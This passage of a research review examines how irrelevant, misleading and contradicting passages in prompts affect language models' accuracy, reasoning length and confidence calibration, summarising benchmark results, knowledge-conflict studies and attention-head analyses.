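| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 (−15.1%) | 54.9 (−23.8%) | 50.2 (−30.3%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 (−15.2%) | 49.3 (−16.1%) | 35.0 (−40.5%) |
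| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 (−64.2%) | 23.0 (−29.2%) | 6.3 (−80.6%) |

Hard negatives did the most damage in every row. The averages exaggerate the falls, however, because they are harmonic means, which divide the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals:

$$H = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/x_i}$$

A single score near zero pulls such a mean down sharply. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.8 on one of the tool-use datasets, which largely explains its average of 6.3. With ordinary means, its average would fall by about 45% instead of 80.6%, and Gemini-2.5-Pro's by about 29% instead of 38.3%.

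Gemini's losses also varied widely by task. With hard negatives, its score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG, a set of questions that need several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics. On BBQ, a test of social bias, Gemini fell from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 from 93.0 to 33.7. *Lost in the Noise* attributes both BBQ drops to random text, but its results table lists them under hard negatives. With random documents, Gemini scored 90.0 on BBQ and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 87.0.

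### Do the hard negatives mislead?

For its three retrieval datasets, *Lost in the Noise* reused the hard negatives that came with the source benchmarks, according to its appendix. One example accompanies the question of who has won the most Grammy awards for album of the year. It names Taylor Swift as the person with the most wins, at four, but later credits the audio engineer Serban Ghenea with five. The passage does more than suggest an answer, because it states two different ones.

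Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the hard negatives for the other datasets. Its instructions prohibited text that implied a different answer, a rule that by itself would produce merely related passages. But they also asked for "typical pitfalls, or near-miss reasoning", which is close to a description of a misleading passage. A filter then removed texts that changed the problem or gave away the correct answer. It did not check whether a text suggested a wrong answer, and its wording described the distractor as an incorrect option, as in a multiple-choice test.

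Some of the generated texts clearly mislead the model. In one BBQ question, Noor Al-Mutairi and Miguel Aguilar refuse to sign a school permission slip, and the model must decide who strictly obeys their husband. The correct answer is that there is not enough information, and the model chose it when no text was added. With the hard negative added, the model cited in its reasoning a story in which Noor listened to a man called Omar and accepted his view, and it concluded that Noor was the obedient one. It inferred this from a story that contained a name from the answer options and a trait similar to the one in the question.

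Other generated texts are merely related to the task. A flight-booking task comes with a long account of the customer's frequent-flyer status, baggage promotions and lack of interest in upgrades, none of which suggests a different booking. Yet Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on the other tool-use dataset, which covers retail, fell from 74.8 to 25.2. The text added to the flight task addresses the reader as "you", as the task does, so a model could mistake it for further instructions. NoisyBench therefore shows that text resembling the question harms reasoning models more than random text does, but it can't show how much of the harm comes from wrong inferences.

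### Similarity, longer reasoning and entropy

The researchers also sorted pairs of question and distractor into five groups by the similarity of their embeddings, the vectors that represent their meaning. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning. Longer distractors did not lead to longer output, so the extra reasoning was not simply a response to more text. *Lost in the Noise* concludes that the models were examining similar distractors for useful information. But the groups combined all three types of distractor, and the most similar distractors were presumably mostly hard negatives, so their content may explain some of the trend.

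In another test, the researchers sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. Without distractors, longer reasoning was associated with higher accuracy on two of the datasets tested and lower accuracy on two others. With hard negatives, it was associated with lower accuracy on all of them. The test compares answers to the same question, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the pattern. But a model may also write more after it has made a mistake, so the extra length could be a symptom of the error.

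Hard negatives also made the models' output less certain by one measure. *Lost in the Noise* increased the number of hard negatives from zero to ten and computed the entropy at each token from the ten most probable continuations. It then scored each answer using the ten highest token entropies. This score rose steadily with the number of hard negatives, which the paper interprets as lower confidence. Part of the rise could come from length, because a longer response has more chances to include very uncertain tokens. The results also combine right and wrong answers, and the score does not measure the confidence the models would have stated.

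### Counting two pieces of fruit

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) shows more directly, with a much simpler task, the effect that longer reasoning can have. The researchers told a model that it had, for example, an apple and an orange, and asked how many fruits it had. The correct answer was always two. Between the statement and the question, they inserted one to five distractors, either numerical statements or snippets of Python code.

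*Lost in the Noise* quotes a problem about a cat and a dog, with a distractor that gives a 46% probability that the cat weighs 325 grams and the dog 148 grams. The numbers concern the same animals and are the type of answer the question requires. They suggest that the problem needs a calculation, though they don't point to a particular result. The code snippets suggest other ways of counting and are harder to classify.

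Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the "controlled" version, they set a budget of reasoning tokens in the prompt and told the model to use all of it. In the "natural" version, they mentioned no budget and compared five answers to each question by length.

With numerical distractors, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little or not at all, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with longer reasoning in both versions. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% in the natural version with five distractors, but did not decline in the controlled one. OpenAI's o3 stayed nearly perfect, perhaps partly because it reasoned more briefly. With code snippets, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80% in the controlled version, while o3 started lower but improved with longer reasoning.

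The controlled version is somewhat artificial, because a model that must spend thousands of tokens counting two objects has little left to reason about except the distractors. But the Claude models also became less accurate on the numerical task when the prompt explicitly allowed them to stop early. The decline did not occur with every kind of added text. On several standard arithmetic collections, including the altered problems of Shi and colleagues, the models stayed accurate at all lengths of reasoning.

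The models' written reasoning helps to explain the errors. Models began with the irrelevant details, moved on to the simple answer, then returned to the details and answered wrongly. They also tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, which is useful in most problems. *Lost in the Noise* later ran a small Qwen3 model on the same numerical task and found that its attention to the distractor was much higher when its answer was wrong. This extra attention could be a cause of the errors or just occur alongside them.

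Text can also mislead a model about what kind of problem it has been given. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions in the style of famous puzzles. One describes a room of *n* people with a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one. The models often recognised the birthday paradox and applied its complicated solution. In the controlled version, adding more distractors tended to improve accuracy, most clearly for o3. The researchers think the extra text made the famous puzzle harder to recognise, so the model focused on the actual question.

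## Passages that contradict stored knowledge

A conflicting passage states a different answer outright, so the model can make an error just by repeating it, whereas a misleading passage causes an error only if the model draws a false inference from it. For example, if a prompt states that Abraham Lincoln was born in 1811, a model that learned 1809 in training could give either year. In *MisleadQA*, false passages of this kind changed the answer far more often than true ones that only suggested the same wrong value. Contextual entrainment, which is stronger for false statements than for true ones, probably adds to the effect.

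A false claim can also cause errors in the answers to later questions. Qian, Zhao and Wu (2023), in *"Merge Conflicts!" Exploring the Impacts of External Distractors to Parametric Knowledge Graphs*, gave GPT-3.5 and the open model MPT-7B a false statement, followed by a chain of questions that each built on the previous answer. In one chain that depended on the capital of China, the statement that this capital is London changed the final answer from China Zun, a skyscraper in Beijing, to The Shard in London. Direct contradictions changed more answers than false statements about other subjects did. Plausible substitutes, such as another city, were more effective than absurd ones, such as an elephant. Answers also changed more readily when the models' initial confidence in them was low.

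### Stubborn or receptive

Early studies disagreed about which answer usually wins. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, trained T5 models on Natural Questions to answer from a retrieved passage. They then took passages that contained the correct answer and replaced it with another name, date or number of the same type. One altered passage states that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917, but when asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany. The researchers compared the share of questions on which a model gave the original answer, $p_o$, with the share on which it gave the substitute, $p_s$:

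$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

They call this the memorization ratio. It leaves out replies that gave neither answer, which were common.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion with ChatGPT, GPT-4 and six other models. They had ChatGPT write a whole passage supporting a different answer, instead of replacing a name. One passage presents Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, cites the government's official website and describes the royal palace there. When the models had only passages like this to read, they mostly adopted the new answer.

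*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reduces the disagreement to two numbers: models kept their stored answers about 47% of the time in the first study and adopted the passage's answer about 96% of the time in the second. The 96% matches ChatGPT's result on PopQA, where its memorization ratio was 3.7% when it read two passages supporting the other answer. Across all eight models, adoption ranged from 84% to 98% on PopQA and from 55% to 97% on StrategyQA.

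The 47% is harder to trace. For their main model, Longpre and colleagues report a ratio of 29.5% on questions from its training data, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. On familiar material, the ratio rose from under 15% in the smallest models to at least 50% in the largest. A model trained instead on the news-article questions in NewsQA gave the original answer up to 75% of the time, depending on the test questions.

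The two numbers therefore don't show the wide variation within each study, but the way researchers write the passage does affect the models' answers. When Xie and colleagues replaced single names, as in the earlier study, the same models mostly kept their stored answers. Given the altered sentence "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", ChatGPT answered Washington, D.C. The mention of the monument still points to the original answer and makes the replacement easy to detect, while a passage written from scratch has no such leftover clues.

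Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested the effect of coherence on 31 open models. Replacing a single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens raised the probability of the false answer in every model, by a median of 0.19. Coherence may not explain the whole increase. In one Pythia model, inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%. In other model families the same filler had mixed effects, sometimes lowering the share considerably.

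The two early studies also differed in how they established what a model knew. Longpre and colleagues kept the questions that a model answered correctly when the prompt included the original passage, so the model may have read the answer there without having stored it. This could explain the 1.5% ratio on unfamiliar questions, where the model often had no stored answer to give.

Xie and colleagues screened more thoroughly. They asked each model for a closed-book answer with supporting background, discarded the questions it declined to answer, and used a separate model to check that the background supported the answer. They then put the background in the prompt and kept only the questions on which the model repeated its answer. After they checked the opposing passages in a similar way, 7,947 of the 14,267 PopQA questions remained for ChatGPT. The screening kept firm answers whether or not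 they were correct, so some of the opposing passages were true.

Training also affects how much a model relies on a passage. When Longpre and colleagues trained T5 models with less relevant passages, the models relied more on stored answers, presumably because the passages had often been useless. Adding altered passages to the training data reduced the memorization ratio on training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that models that read many retrieved passages at once also relied little on memory, although 2% to 15% of memorized answers remained even after the researchers altered every passage.

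### Alone, or after committing to an answer

Jeripity Venkata argues that the literature looks contradictory because it mixes three situations. When a model sees only a passage and a question, its response depends most on the quality of the passage. When the prompt also includes the model's own answer, its response depends mainly on how firmly training has fixed that answer. When the instructions specify which source to use, they matter more than either of these factors.

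To test this, Jeripity Venkata wrote an assertive sentence for each of 450 PopQA questions, giving a wrong answer of the right type. For a film directed by Gus Trikonis, for example, the sentence named David Nutter as the director. In the simplest condition, the prompt contained only this sentence and the question. In the commitment condition, the prompt first showed the question and the model's own closed-book answer as an earlier exchange, then stated that a new source disagreed, gave the sentence, and repeated the question. In a smaller test with 100 questions, the prompt instructed the models to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

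The table shows how often each model gave the sentence's answer, in percent. "Obscure" and "popular" are the bottom and top thirds of the questions by Wikipedia page views.

| Model | Sentence alone | After committing | After committing, obscure | After committing, popular | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
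| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time when the sentence stood alone and 85.1% of the time after the model had committed to an answer. The other models also followed it less after committing, though Gemini's rate barely changed. DeepSeek V3 had the largest drop, but about a quarter of its replies after committing gave neither the sentence's answer nor its own first answer.

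Commitment may not explain the whole effect, because the prompt also included a warning that the new source disagreed, which could make a model more careful by itself. In a milder version, the prompt only reminded the model of its earlier answer in the same message. Claude then followed the sentence 94.2% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.2%.

Xie and colleagues had found a similar effect with passages. GPT-4's memorization ratio was 8.9% with two passages against its stored answer, but 65.4% with one passage on each side. They call this confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that agrees with the stored answer. ChatGPT's choice also depended more on the detail in the opposing passage than in the supporting one. It chose the opposing answer 56.7% of the time when each answer had a full passage. This fell to 18.8% when the researchers cut the opposing passage down to the bare answer, whereas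 cutting down the supporting passage made almost no difference.

### Did the models know the answers?

Jeripity Venkata did not screen out questions the models could not already answer. Closed-book accuracy was 62.0% for GPT-5.5, 52.0% for Claude and 39.6% for DeepSeek V3. Claude's own answer was therefore wrong, and perhaps a guess, on almost half of the questions, so the 99.1% does not measure how often it gives up correct knowledge.

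Failing to screen out questions the model couldn't answer probably makes little difference for Claude. It followed the lone sentence on 98.7% of the popular questions, where it presumably knew more of the answers. With the milder reminder, it did so on 93.2% of the questions it had answered correctly and 95.4% of those it had answered wrongly. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 56.6% and 83.0%, so pooling known and unknown facts greatly overstates how easily that model abandons what it knows.

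The lack of screening also makes the effect of popularity harder to interpret. After committing, Claude followed the sentence on 95.3% of obscure questions and 71.7% of popular ones. Across the five models, each unit increase in the logarithm of page views lowered the odds of following by 31% to 40%. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to how often the fact appeared in a model's training data. But models also store fewer obscure facts, and the regression does not control for whether the closed-book answer was correct. Some of the effect may therefore reflect whether a model has a stored answer at all, rather than how strongly it is stored.

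Small models can appear to defer to the prompt when they don't know the answer. In tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, small models almost never gave a book's true author when the prompt named a false one, but the GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models also named the true author in 0% of cases without any false statement. On capital cities, which most of the larger models knew well, 17 of the 31 models were clearly more likely to answer from memory when the country's name was mentioned more often. The effect was absent in Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, perhaps because models trained on enough text store even rare facts firmly, or because the frequency estimates fit Qwen's training data badly.

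Studies usually find that models resist contradiction more when a fact is familiar, but there are exceptions. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports the reverse in experiments that set the strength of the model's prior belief instead of estimating it. The model resisted new evidence less for rules it had seen more in training.

### What the task asks for

In Jeripity Venkata's study, the instructions had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence every time. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed it in 6.1% of cases and Claude in 7.6%, so both models evidently still had their stored answers when they followed the false sentence under other instructions. Llama and DeepSeek followed this instruction much less reliably.

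Wording that doesn't mention sources can also affect whether a model answers from the passage or from memory. Fouilhé and colleagues compared a plain question about a country's capital with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course, the capital of". Changes of this sort shifted the share of memorized answers by up to 95 percentage points in Qwen3-14B. How often a model follows the passage under one prompt is therefore weak evidence of whether it generally favors the passage or its stored knowledge.

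In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) varied the task more systematically. They also screened the questions, counting an answer as a model's belief only if the model gave it under several phrasings and rejected the alternative. They then gave each model a passage that supported its belief, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model attributes the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder from an asteroid impact, a plausible contradiction is that Mars's gravity caused them, and an absurd one is that a dance party did.

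The contradiction made little difference when the model had to copy a sentence from the passage, but it did more harm when the model was instructed to answer a question from the passage alone. On the question task, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an absurd passage than with one that matched its stored knowledge, which suggests that this knowledge interfered despite the instruction.

When GPT-5.2 had to ignore the passage and answer from stored knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with a supporting passage, 71.8% with an absurd contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. The questions had four options, so 33.7% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing, though the errors were probably not random. The model's readiness to accept plausible text would have helped on the task that required it to use the passage.

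This test differs from the previous study's in more than the model, so GPT-5.5's 6.1% there is weaker evidence against this result than it seems. Jeripity Venkata used one bare sentence with a randomly chosen answer and warned that it might be wrong. Sun and colleagues took their plausible passages from datasets in which a question has two or more acceptable answers. These passages were real supporting texts, and many of their claims may have been true. A model that chose the passage's answer broke the instruction but did not necessarily state something false.

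Sun and colleagues also found that the conflict affects models that grade other models' answers. In one example, the question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer was "yes". The reply also said yes, but it repeated dangerous advice from the supplied passage, such as applying motor oil to the tooth. GPT-4o, the grader, marked the reply wrong because the advice was harmful, although its task was only to compare the reply with the reference. Many studies of distraction use graders of this kind, and a grader that marks replies wrong for containing false statements can undercount how often a model followed a false passage.

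### Memory heads and context heads

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for the point inside a model at which either the stored answer or the one in the prompt prevails. For example, they told the model that the capital of France is Rome, then asked it for the capital of France. They used only facts that the model recalled correctly without the false statement. Their main analysis covered GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two small models that predate the era of chat assistants.

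Jin and colleagues disabled parts of the network one at a time and identified three stages. Early layers build up information about the words in the prompt. Attention heads then carry the question to the last token, where the model produces its answer. In later layers, "memory heads" bring in the stored answer ("Paris") and "context heads" copy the asserted one ("Rome"). They locate the conflict at the point where the outputs of these two kinds of head are combined.

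Disabling heads of one type made the models use the other source more often. Across eight models, disabling context heads raised the use of stored capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%, and disabling memory heads raised the use of asserted capitals from 50.3% to 88.8%. Since nothing else in the models changed, this is good evidence that these heads influence which capital the models give.

The analysis also suggests a mechanism for confirmation bias. When the prompt contained both a true and a false statement about the capital, GPT-2 XL chose the true one 97.6% of the time. It copied the answer from that statement instead of recalling it from the country's name. A passage that agrees with the stored answer therefore gives the model a second way to produce it.

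The division into two types of head is too simple. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, compared one-sentence conflicts with coherent paragraphs in the small model Gemma-2b. They identified the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the asserted answer in one-sentence conflicts. With a coherent paragraph, removing two of these heads decreased that probability. A head's role evidently depends on what earlier layers pass to it.

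The effects of removing several heads were also not additive. With a coherent false paragraph, the stored answer had an average probability of 0.03. Removing the most useful head raised this to 0.12 and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it to only 0.14. Li and colleagues therefore propose a method that selects only heads with consistent effects across types of conflict, and runs the model twice so that one intervention does not disturb the next. The results fit the behavioural evidence that how much models rely on memory or the text also changes with the form of the passage. None of this work covers current frontier models, so their mechanisms may differ.

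### When following is an error

Whether a model should follow a passage that contradicts its stored knowledge depends on the task and on the facts, but studies of conflict often report only the rate at which models follow false passages. If a user asks what a document claims, the model should report the claim even if it is false. If the user asks about the world, following a false passage is an error, and so is keeping an outdated answer when the passage is right. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of the men's football world champions. Argentina held the title from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final, and a model trained before that match needs to accept a passage reporting the result.

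A model may often follow false passages because it accepts any passage, or because its sources are usually reliable. *ClashEval* (2024) distinguishes these explanations by also testing passages that correct the model's errors. When only the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o chose the passage's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When only the passage was right, they chose it 90.3% and 90.1% of the time. Both models could tell true passages from false ones to some extent, but Claude Opus did so much better, which the second pair of figures alone would not show.

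Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, show why no fixed preference for either source can work everywhere. They score a correct answer as 1, a wrong one as −1 and an abstention as 0. If a share $\pi$ of the passages is right, a method that does not take $\pi$ into account has the average score

$$S(\pi) = \pi\,S(1) + (1-\pi)\,S(0)$$

where $S(1)$ is its score on right passages and $S(0)$ its score on wrong ones. A method that always follows the passage scores $2\pi - 1$, which is excellent when nearly all passages are right and terrible when few are. A method that always trusts memory has the opposite weakness when the passages contain facts that the model lacks.

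Their experiments support this. They gave models questions with facts from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, and sometimes replaced the fact that led to the answer with a false one. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, methods that followed the supplied facts, or let the model choose whether to follow them, scored between 64 and 72 on a scale from −100 to 100 when the facts were right, and between −57 and −74 when the crucial fact was false.

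Detecting a disagreement doesn't show which source is right. AdaCAD, one of the methods tested, pushes the model towards the supplied text more strongly the more that text changes its predictions. On questions that Llama-3.1-8B could answer correctly without the supplied facts, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer for 69.7% of the false contexts, compared with 19.9% for an ordinary prompt. With the ordinary prompt, the model mostly abstained, and AdaCAD turned abstentions into errors. The size of the disagreement was about the same whether the model's own answer was right or wrong.

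Pham and Tran conclude that a system needs separate evidence about each source and an estimate of how often passages are right. Their system takes that estimate as an input. Given the correct value, it beat the best fixed method by 21 to 26 points with Qwen when half or fewer of the contexts were right. The advantage disappeared when nearly all contexts were right, because following them was already the best policy. In practice somebody has to supply the estimate, and few operators of search systems know what share of their results are false.

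### How far confidence should move

Bayes' rule shows how much a conflicting passage should change a model's confidence. Suppose that, before reading, the model gives its stored answer a probability of 0.90, the answer in the passage 0.02, and all other answers together 0.08. If the passage's answer is true, the passage asserts it with probability 0.8. If it is false, the passage asserts it anyway with probability $\varepsilon$, which for simplicity is the same whichever other answer is true. The probability of the passage's answer after reading is then

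$$P(\text{passage's answer} \mid \text{passage}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.8}{0.02 \times 0.8 + 0.98\,\varepsilon}$$

A careful reference work might have an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, and a careless website 0.10.

| Answer | Before reading | After, with $\varepsilon$ = 0.01 | After, with $\varepsilon$ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answer | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Passage's answer | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
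| All others | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The passage, question and stored knowledge are the same in both cases, but the model should switch answers in the first and keep its own in the second. The break-even point is an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.016. Below it, the passage's answer is more likely true than not, which is also when Pham and Tran's scoring makes it worth giving. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) makes the same point about claims that state a probability, which have a correct Bayesian response only given a model of the source.

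The example also helps us judge the influences described above. A firmly stored fact should resist contradiction more, because its starting probability is higher. Coherence should count only to the extent that false passages are less coherent than true ones, and language models can now easily write fluent falsehoods. A second independent source with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.10 would raise the probability of the passage's answer from 0.14 to 0.57. A second copy of the same text should change nothing, but Sun and colleagues found that repeating a passage made models rely on it more.

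In both cases the model should end up less confident in its best answer than the 0.90 it started with, even if that answer turns out to be correct. Its confidence should be 0.62 if it switches to the new answer and 0.79 if it keeps the stored one.

Unlike contradicting passages, off-topic, related and misleading passages should barely change the confidence of a model that reads them correctly. A sentence about basalt is as likely to appear in the prompt whether Lincoln was born in 1809 or 1811, and so is one about his law practice in Springfield. When a passage is equally probable under every answer, that probability cancels out of Bayes' rule and confidence stays the same. Misleading passages can provide slight evidence. California's minimum wage in 2016 is some guide to the figure for 2015, but it should hardly affect a model that already knows the 2015 figure.

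## How sure the model is when each kind of passage leads it wrong

Language models don't adjust their confidence according to Bayes' rule. In the most direct comparison so far, the models' stated confidence hardly changed when added passages contradicted the correct one, and it rose when the added passages were useless.

### Splitting a change in overconfidence

Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, so any change in it has two parts:

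$$\Delta\,\text{overconfidence} = \Delta\,\text{confidence} - \Delta\,\text{accuracy}$$

Suppose a model that reads only a gold passage has a mean confidence of 92% and an accuracy of 86%, so it is overconfident by 6 points. Adding a conflicting passage lowers confidence to 91% and accuracy to 55%. Overconfidence rises by 30 points, entirely because accuracy falls. Adding an off-topic passage instead raises confidence to 96% and lowers accuracy to 85%. Overconfidence then rises by 5 points, 4 of which come from higher confidence.

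The conflicting passage does more damage than the off-topic one, because it makes the answers much worse while the confidence shown to the user barely changes. A program that accepts every answer above 90% confidence would let through many more errors. With the off-topic passage, the answers are about as accurate as before, but more of the wrong ones score above 90%.

Abstentions complicate the split because, if a study leaves them out, a passage that makes the model decline its hardest questions will change both averages, even if every remaining answer stays the same. Expected calibration error (ECE) is also an imperfect measure of overconfidence, since it can be larger than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, though never smaller.

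### Adding passages to a gold passage

Liu and colleagues compared three kinds of added passage, using Llama-3.1-8B and a related reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Each prompt contained a gold passage, either alone or with two added passages of the same kind. "Irrelevant" passages were off-topic, "relevant" ones were on the topic but lacked the answer, and "counterfactual" ones supported a wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the added passages, each about as long as the gold passage. The models gave an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%.

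On Natural Questions and Bamboogle, counterfactual passages raised ECE by 31.6 percentage points in Llama and 35.1 in the DeepSeek model, while stated confidence stayed about the same. Llama's ECE averaged 0.105 on the two datasets with the gold passage alone. With counterfactual passages, it was at least 0.365 on both datasets, wherever the gold passage was placed.

Irrelevant and relevant passages raised ECE much less, but both raised stated confidence. All three kinds lowered AUROC, and the table gives the reported falls in percentage points.

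| Added passages | AUROC fall, Llama | AUROC fall, DeepSeek | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two irrelevant | 8.6 | 15.7 | Rose |
| Two relevant | 4.6 | 10.7 | Rose |
| Two counterfactual | 9.1 | 16.1 | About the same |

A second test covered HotpotQA and StrategyQA as well, and placed the gold passage first, second or third. Averaging over the four datasets and three positions gives these values:

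| Passages | ECE, Llama | AUROC, Llama | ECE, DeepSeek | AUROC, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold only | 0.093 | 0.684 | 0.108 | 0.653 |
| Gold and two irrelevant | 0.163 | 0.549 | 0.121 | 0.606 |
| Gold and two relevant | 0.142 | 0.580 | 0.131 | 0.598 |
| Gold and two counterfactual | 0.492 | 0.504 | 0.491 | 0.494 |

When the models were given counterfactual passages, their stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Average confidence hardly changed, so the rise in expected calibration error (ECE) must come almost entirely from lower accuracy. If the models were overconfident both with and without these passages, their accuracy on Natural Questions and Bamboogle fell by roughly 33 percentage points.

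One question was which planet Maggie's alien father comes from in an episode of *The Simpsons*. The gold passage gives Rigel VII, and the two false ones give Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Llama wrote that the passages conflicted but still chose Omicron Persei 8 with 80% confidence, which it called moderate. It also wrongly stated that the passage about Blargon-7 didn't identify the planet as the alien's home. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it to follow rules for each kind of passage, its confidence fell to 10%, but it answered "Xenon Prime", which appears in none of the passages.

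The results were worst on StrategyQA, where Llama's ECE rose from 0.046 to between 0.492 and 0.648. AUROC fell as low as 0.290, so wrong answers usually had higher confidence than right ones. StrategyQA has only yes-or-no questions, so two false passages always support the same wrong answer and outnumber the gold passage. A reader who trusted all three equally would also choose that answer. The experiment therefore measures the effect of outnumbering the gold passage as well as the effect of contradicting it, and a single false passage might do less harm.

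The rise in confidence after useless text is harder to explain. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra text itself makes models falsely certain. The similar results for relevant and irrelevant passages fit this idea, but the study had no control for quantity, such as three copies of the gold passage. Confidence could also rise because the gold passage stands out next to an irrelevant one. Either way, if more of the stated confidence values are close to 100%, they separate right answers from wrong ones less well, which would explain the drop in AUROC.

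The published comparison reports ECE, AUROC and average confidence but not accuracy, so it doesn't show how much of the additional overconfidence with useless text came from higher confidence and how much from lower accuracy. In tests by Mazuryk and colleagues, adding random passages to a gold passage reduced newer models' accuracy only slightly. If the drop was similarly small in the published comparison, higher confidence caused most of the additional overconfidence.

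The data don't show whether irrelevant or relevant passages harm calibration more. The reported drops in AUROC are larger for irrelevant text in both models, but in the second test the DeepSeek model did slightly worse with relevant text. The 95% confidence intervals are also wide, at ±0.035 for the three larger datasets and ±0.080 for Bamboogle, which has only 150 questions.

The study has no separate category for misleading passages. The instructions for relevant passages ruled out any information that could lead to an alternative answer, although some of these passages described the same relation for other people or things and may have been mildly misleading. The counterfactual passages contradict the gold passage but not necessarily the model's stored knowledge, because Liu and colleagues did not select questions based on the model's closed-book answers. Their lenient grading can pass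 a reply that lists both sides of a conflict, which would make the models look more accurate and less overconfident than they were.

### When no passage contains the correct answer

Liu and colleagues also tested Llama without the gold passage. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

| Passages in the prompt | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant only | 0.273 | 0.738 |
| Relevant only | 0.258 | 0.690 |
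| Counterfactual only | 0.777 | 0.416 |

An ECE of 0.777 is close to the maximum of 1. Unless the model was severely underconfident, which is very unlikely, its mean confidence was at least 78% and its accuracy at most 22%. It evidently repeated the false answers with high confidence. That may be reasonable when the model doesn't know the answer and nothing in the prompt contradicts the false one, but the user still gets a confident error.

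Surprisingly, Llama's average ECE was 0.538 without any passages, about twice as high as with only irrelevant ones, although the two tests may have used different prompts. The most likely explanation is that the model stated lower confidence when no passage answered the question. A refusal with a confidence of zero would also count as a perfectly calibrated wrong answer. Irrelevant passages therefore probably lower confidence when they appear without a gold passage, even though they raise it when they accompany one.

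Calibration was worse with real search results than with generated relevant passages. Llama's ECE averaged 0.409 with three passages from a keyword search and 0.258 with generated relevant passages alone, and it was higher with the search results on all four datasets. Some of the searches must have found a gold passage, which should have helped. The search results probably also included misleading or conflicting passages, which would fit the finding by Amiraz and colleagues that retrieved passages distract more than generated text on a related topic.

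### How well the model knew the answer

Zhou and colleagues examined how the effect depends on stored knowledge. They sorted questions into "highly known", "maybe known", "weakly known" and "unknown" based on repeated closed-book answers. Each prompt contained either ten negative passages or one positive and nine negative. The negative passages came from a search followed by reranking, so presumably most were related to the question and some were misleading.

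The tests used a Llama model on English questions and a Qwen model on Chinese ones, both with about 7 billion parameters. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) for several confidence signals, leaving out refusals.

| Signal and language | No passages | Ten negative | One positive, nine negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer, English | 0.445 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Stated with the answer, Chinese | 0.477 | 0.441 | 0.119 |
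| Stated in a separate turn, English | 0.339 | 0.190 | 0.183 |
| Stated in a separate turn, Chinese | 0.448 | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| Agreement between samples, English | 0.127 | 0.192 | 0.026 |
| Agreement between samples, Chinese | 0.250 | 0.261 | 0.078 |

Ten negative passages made agreement less predictive of correctness but improved the Brier score of stated confidence. Llama may have lowered its stated confidence when none of the passages answered the question, as it seems to have done in the test with only irrelevant passages.

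Replacing one of the ten negative passages with a positive one reduced the Brier score for agreement from 0.192 to 0.026 in English. With nineteen negative passages alongside the positive one, the score was 0.028. Having the answer in the prompt evidently mattered much more than the number of negative passages.

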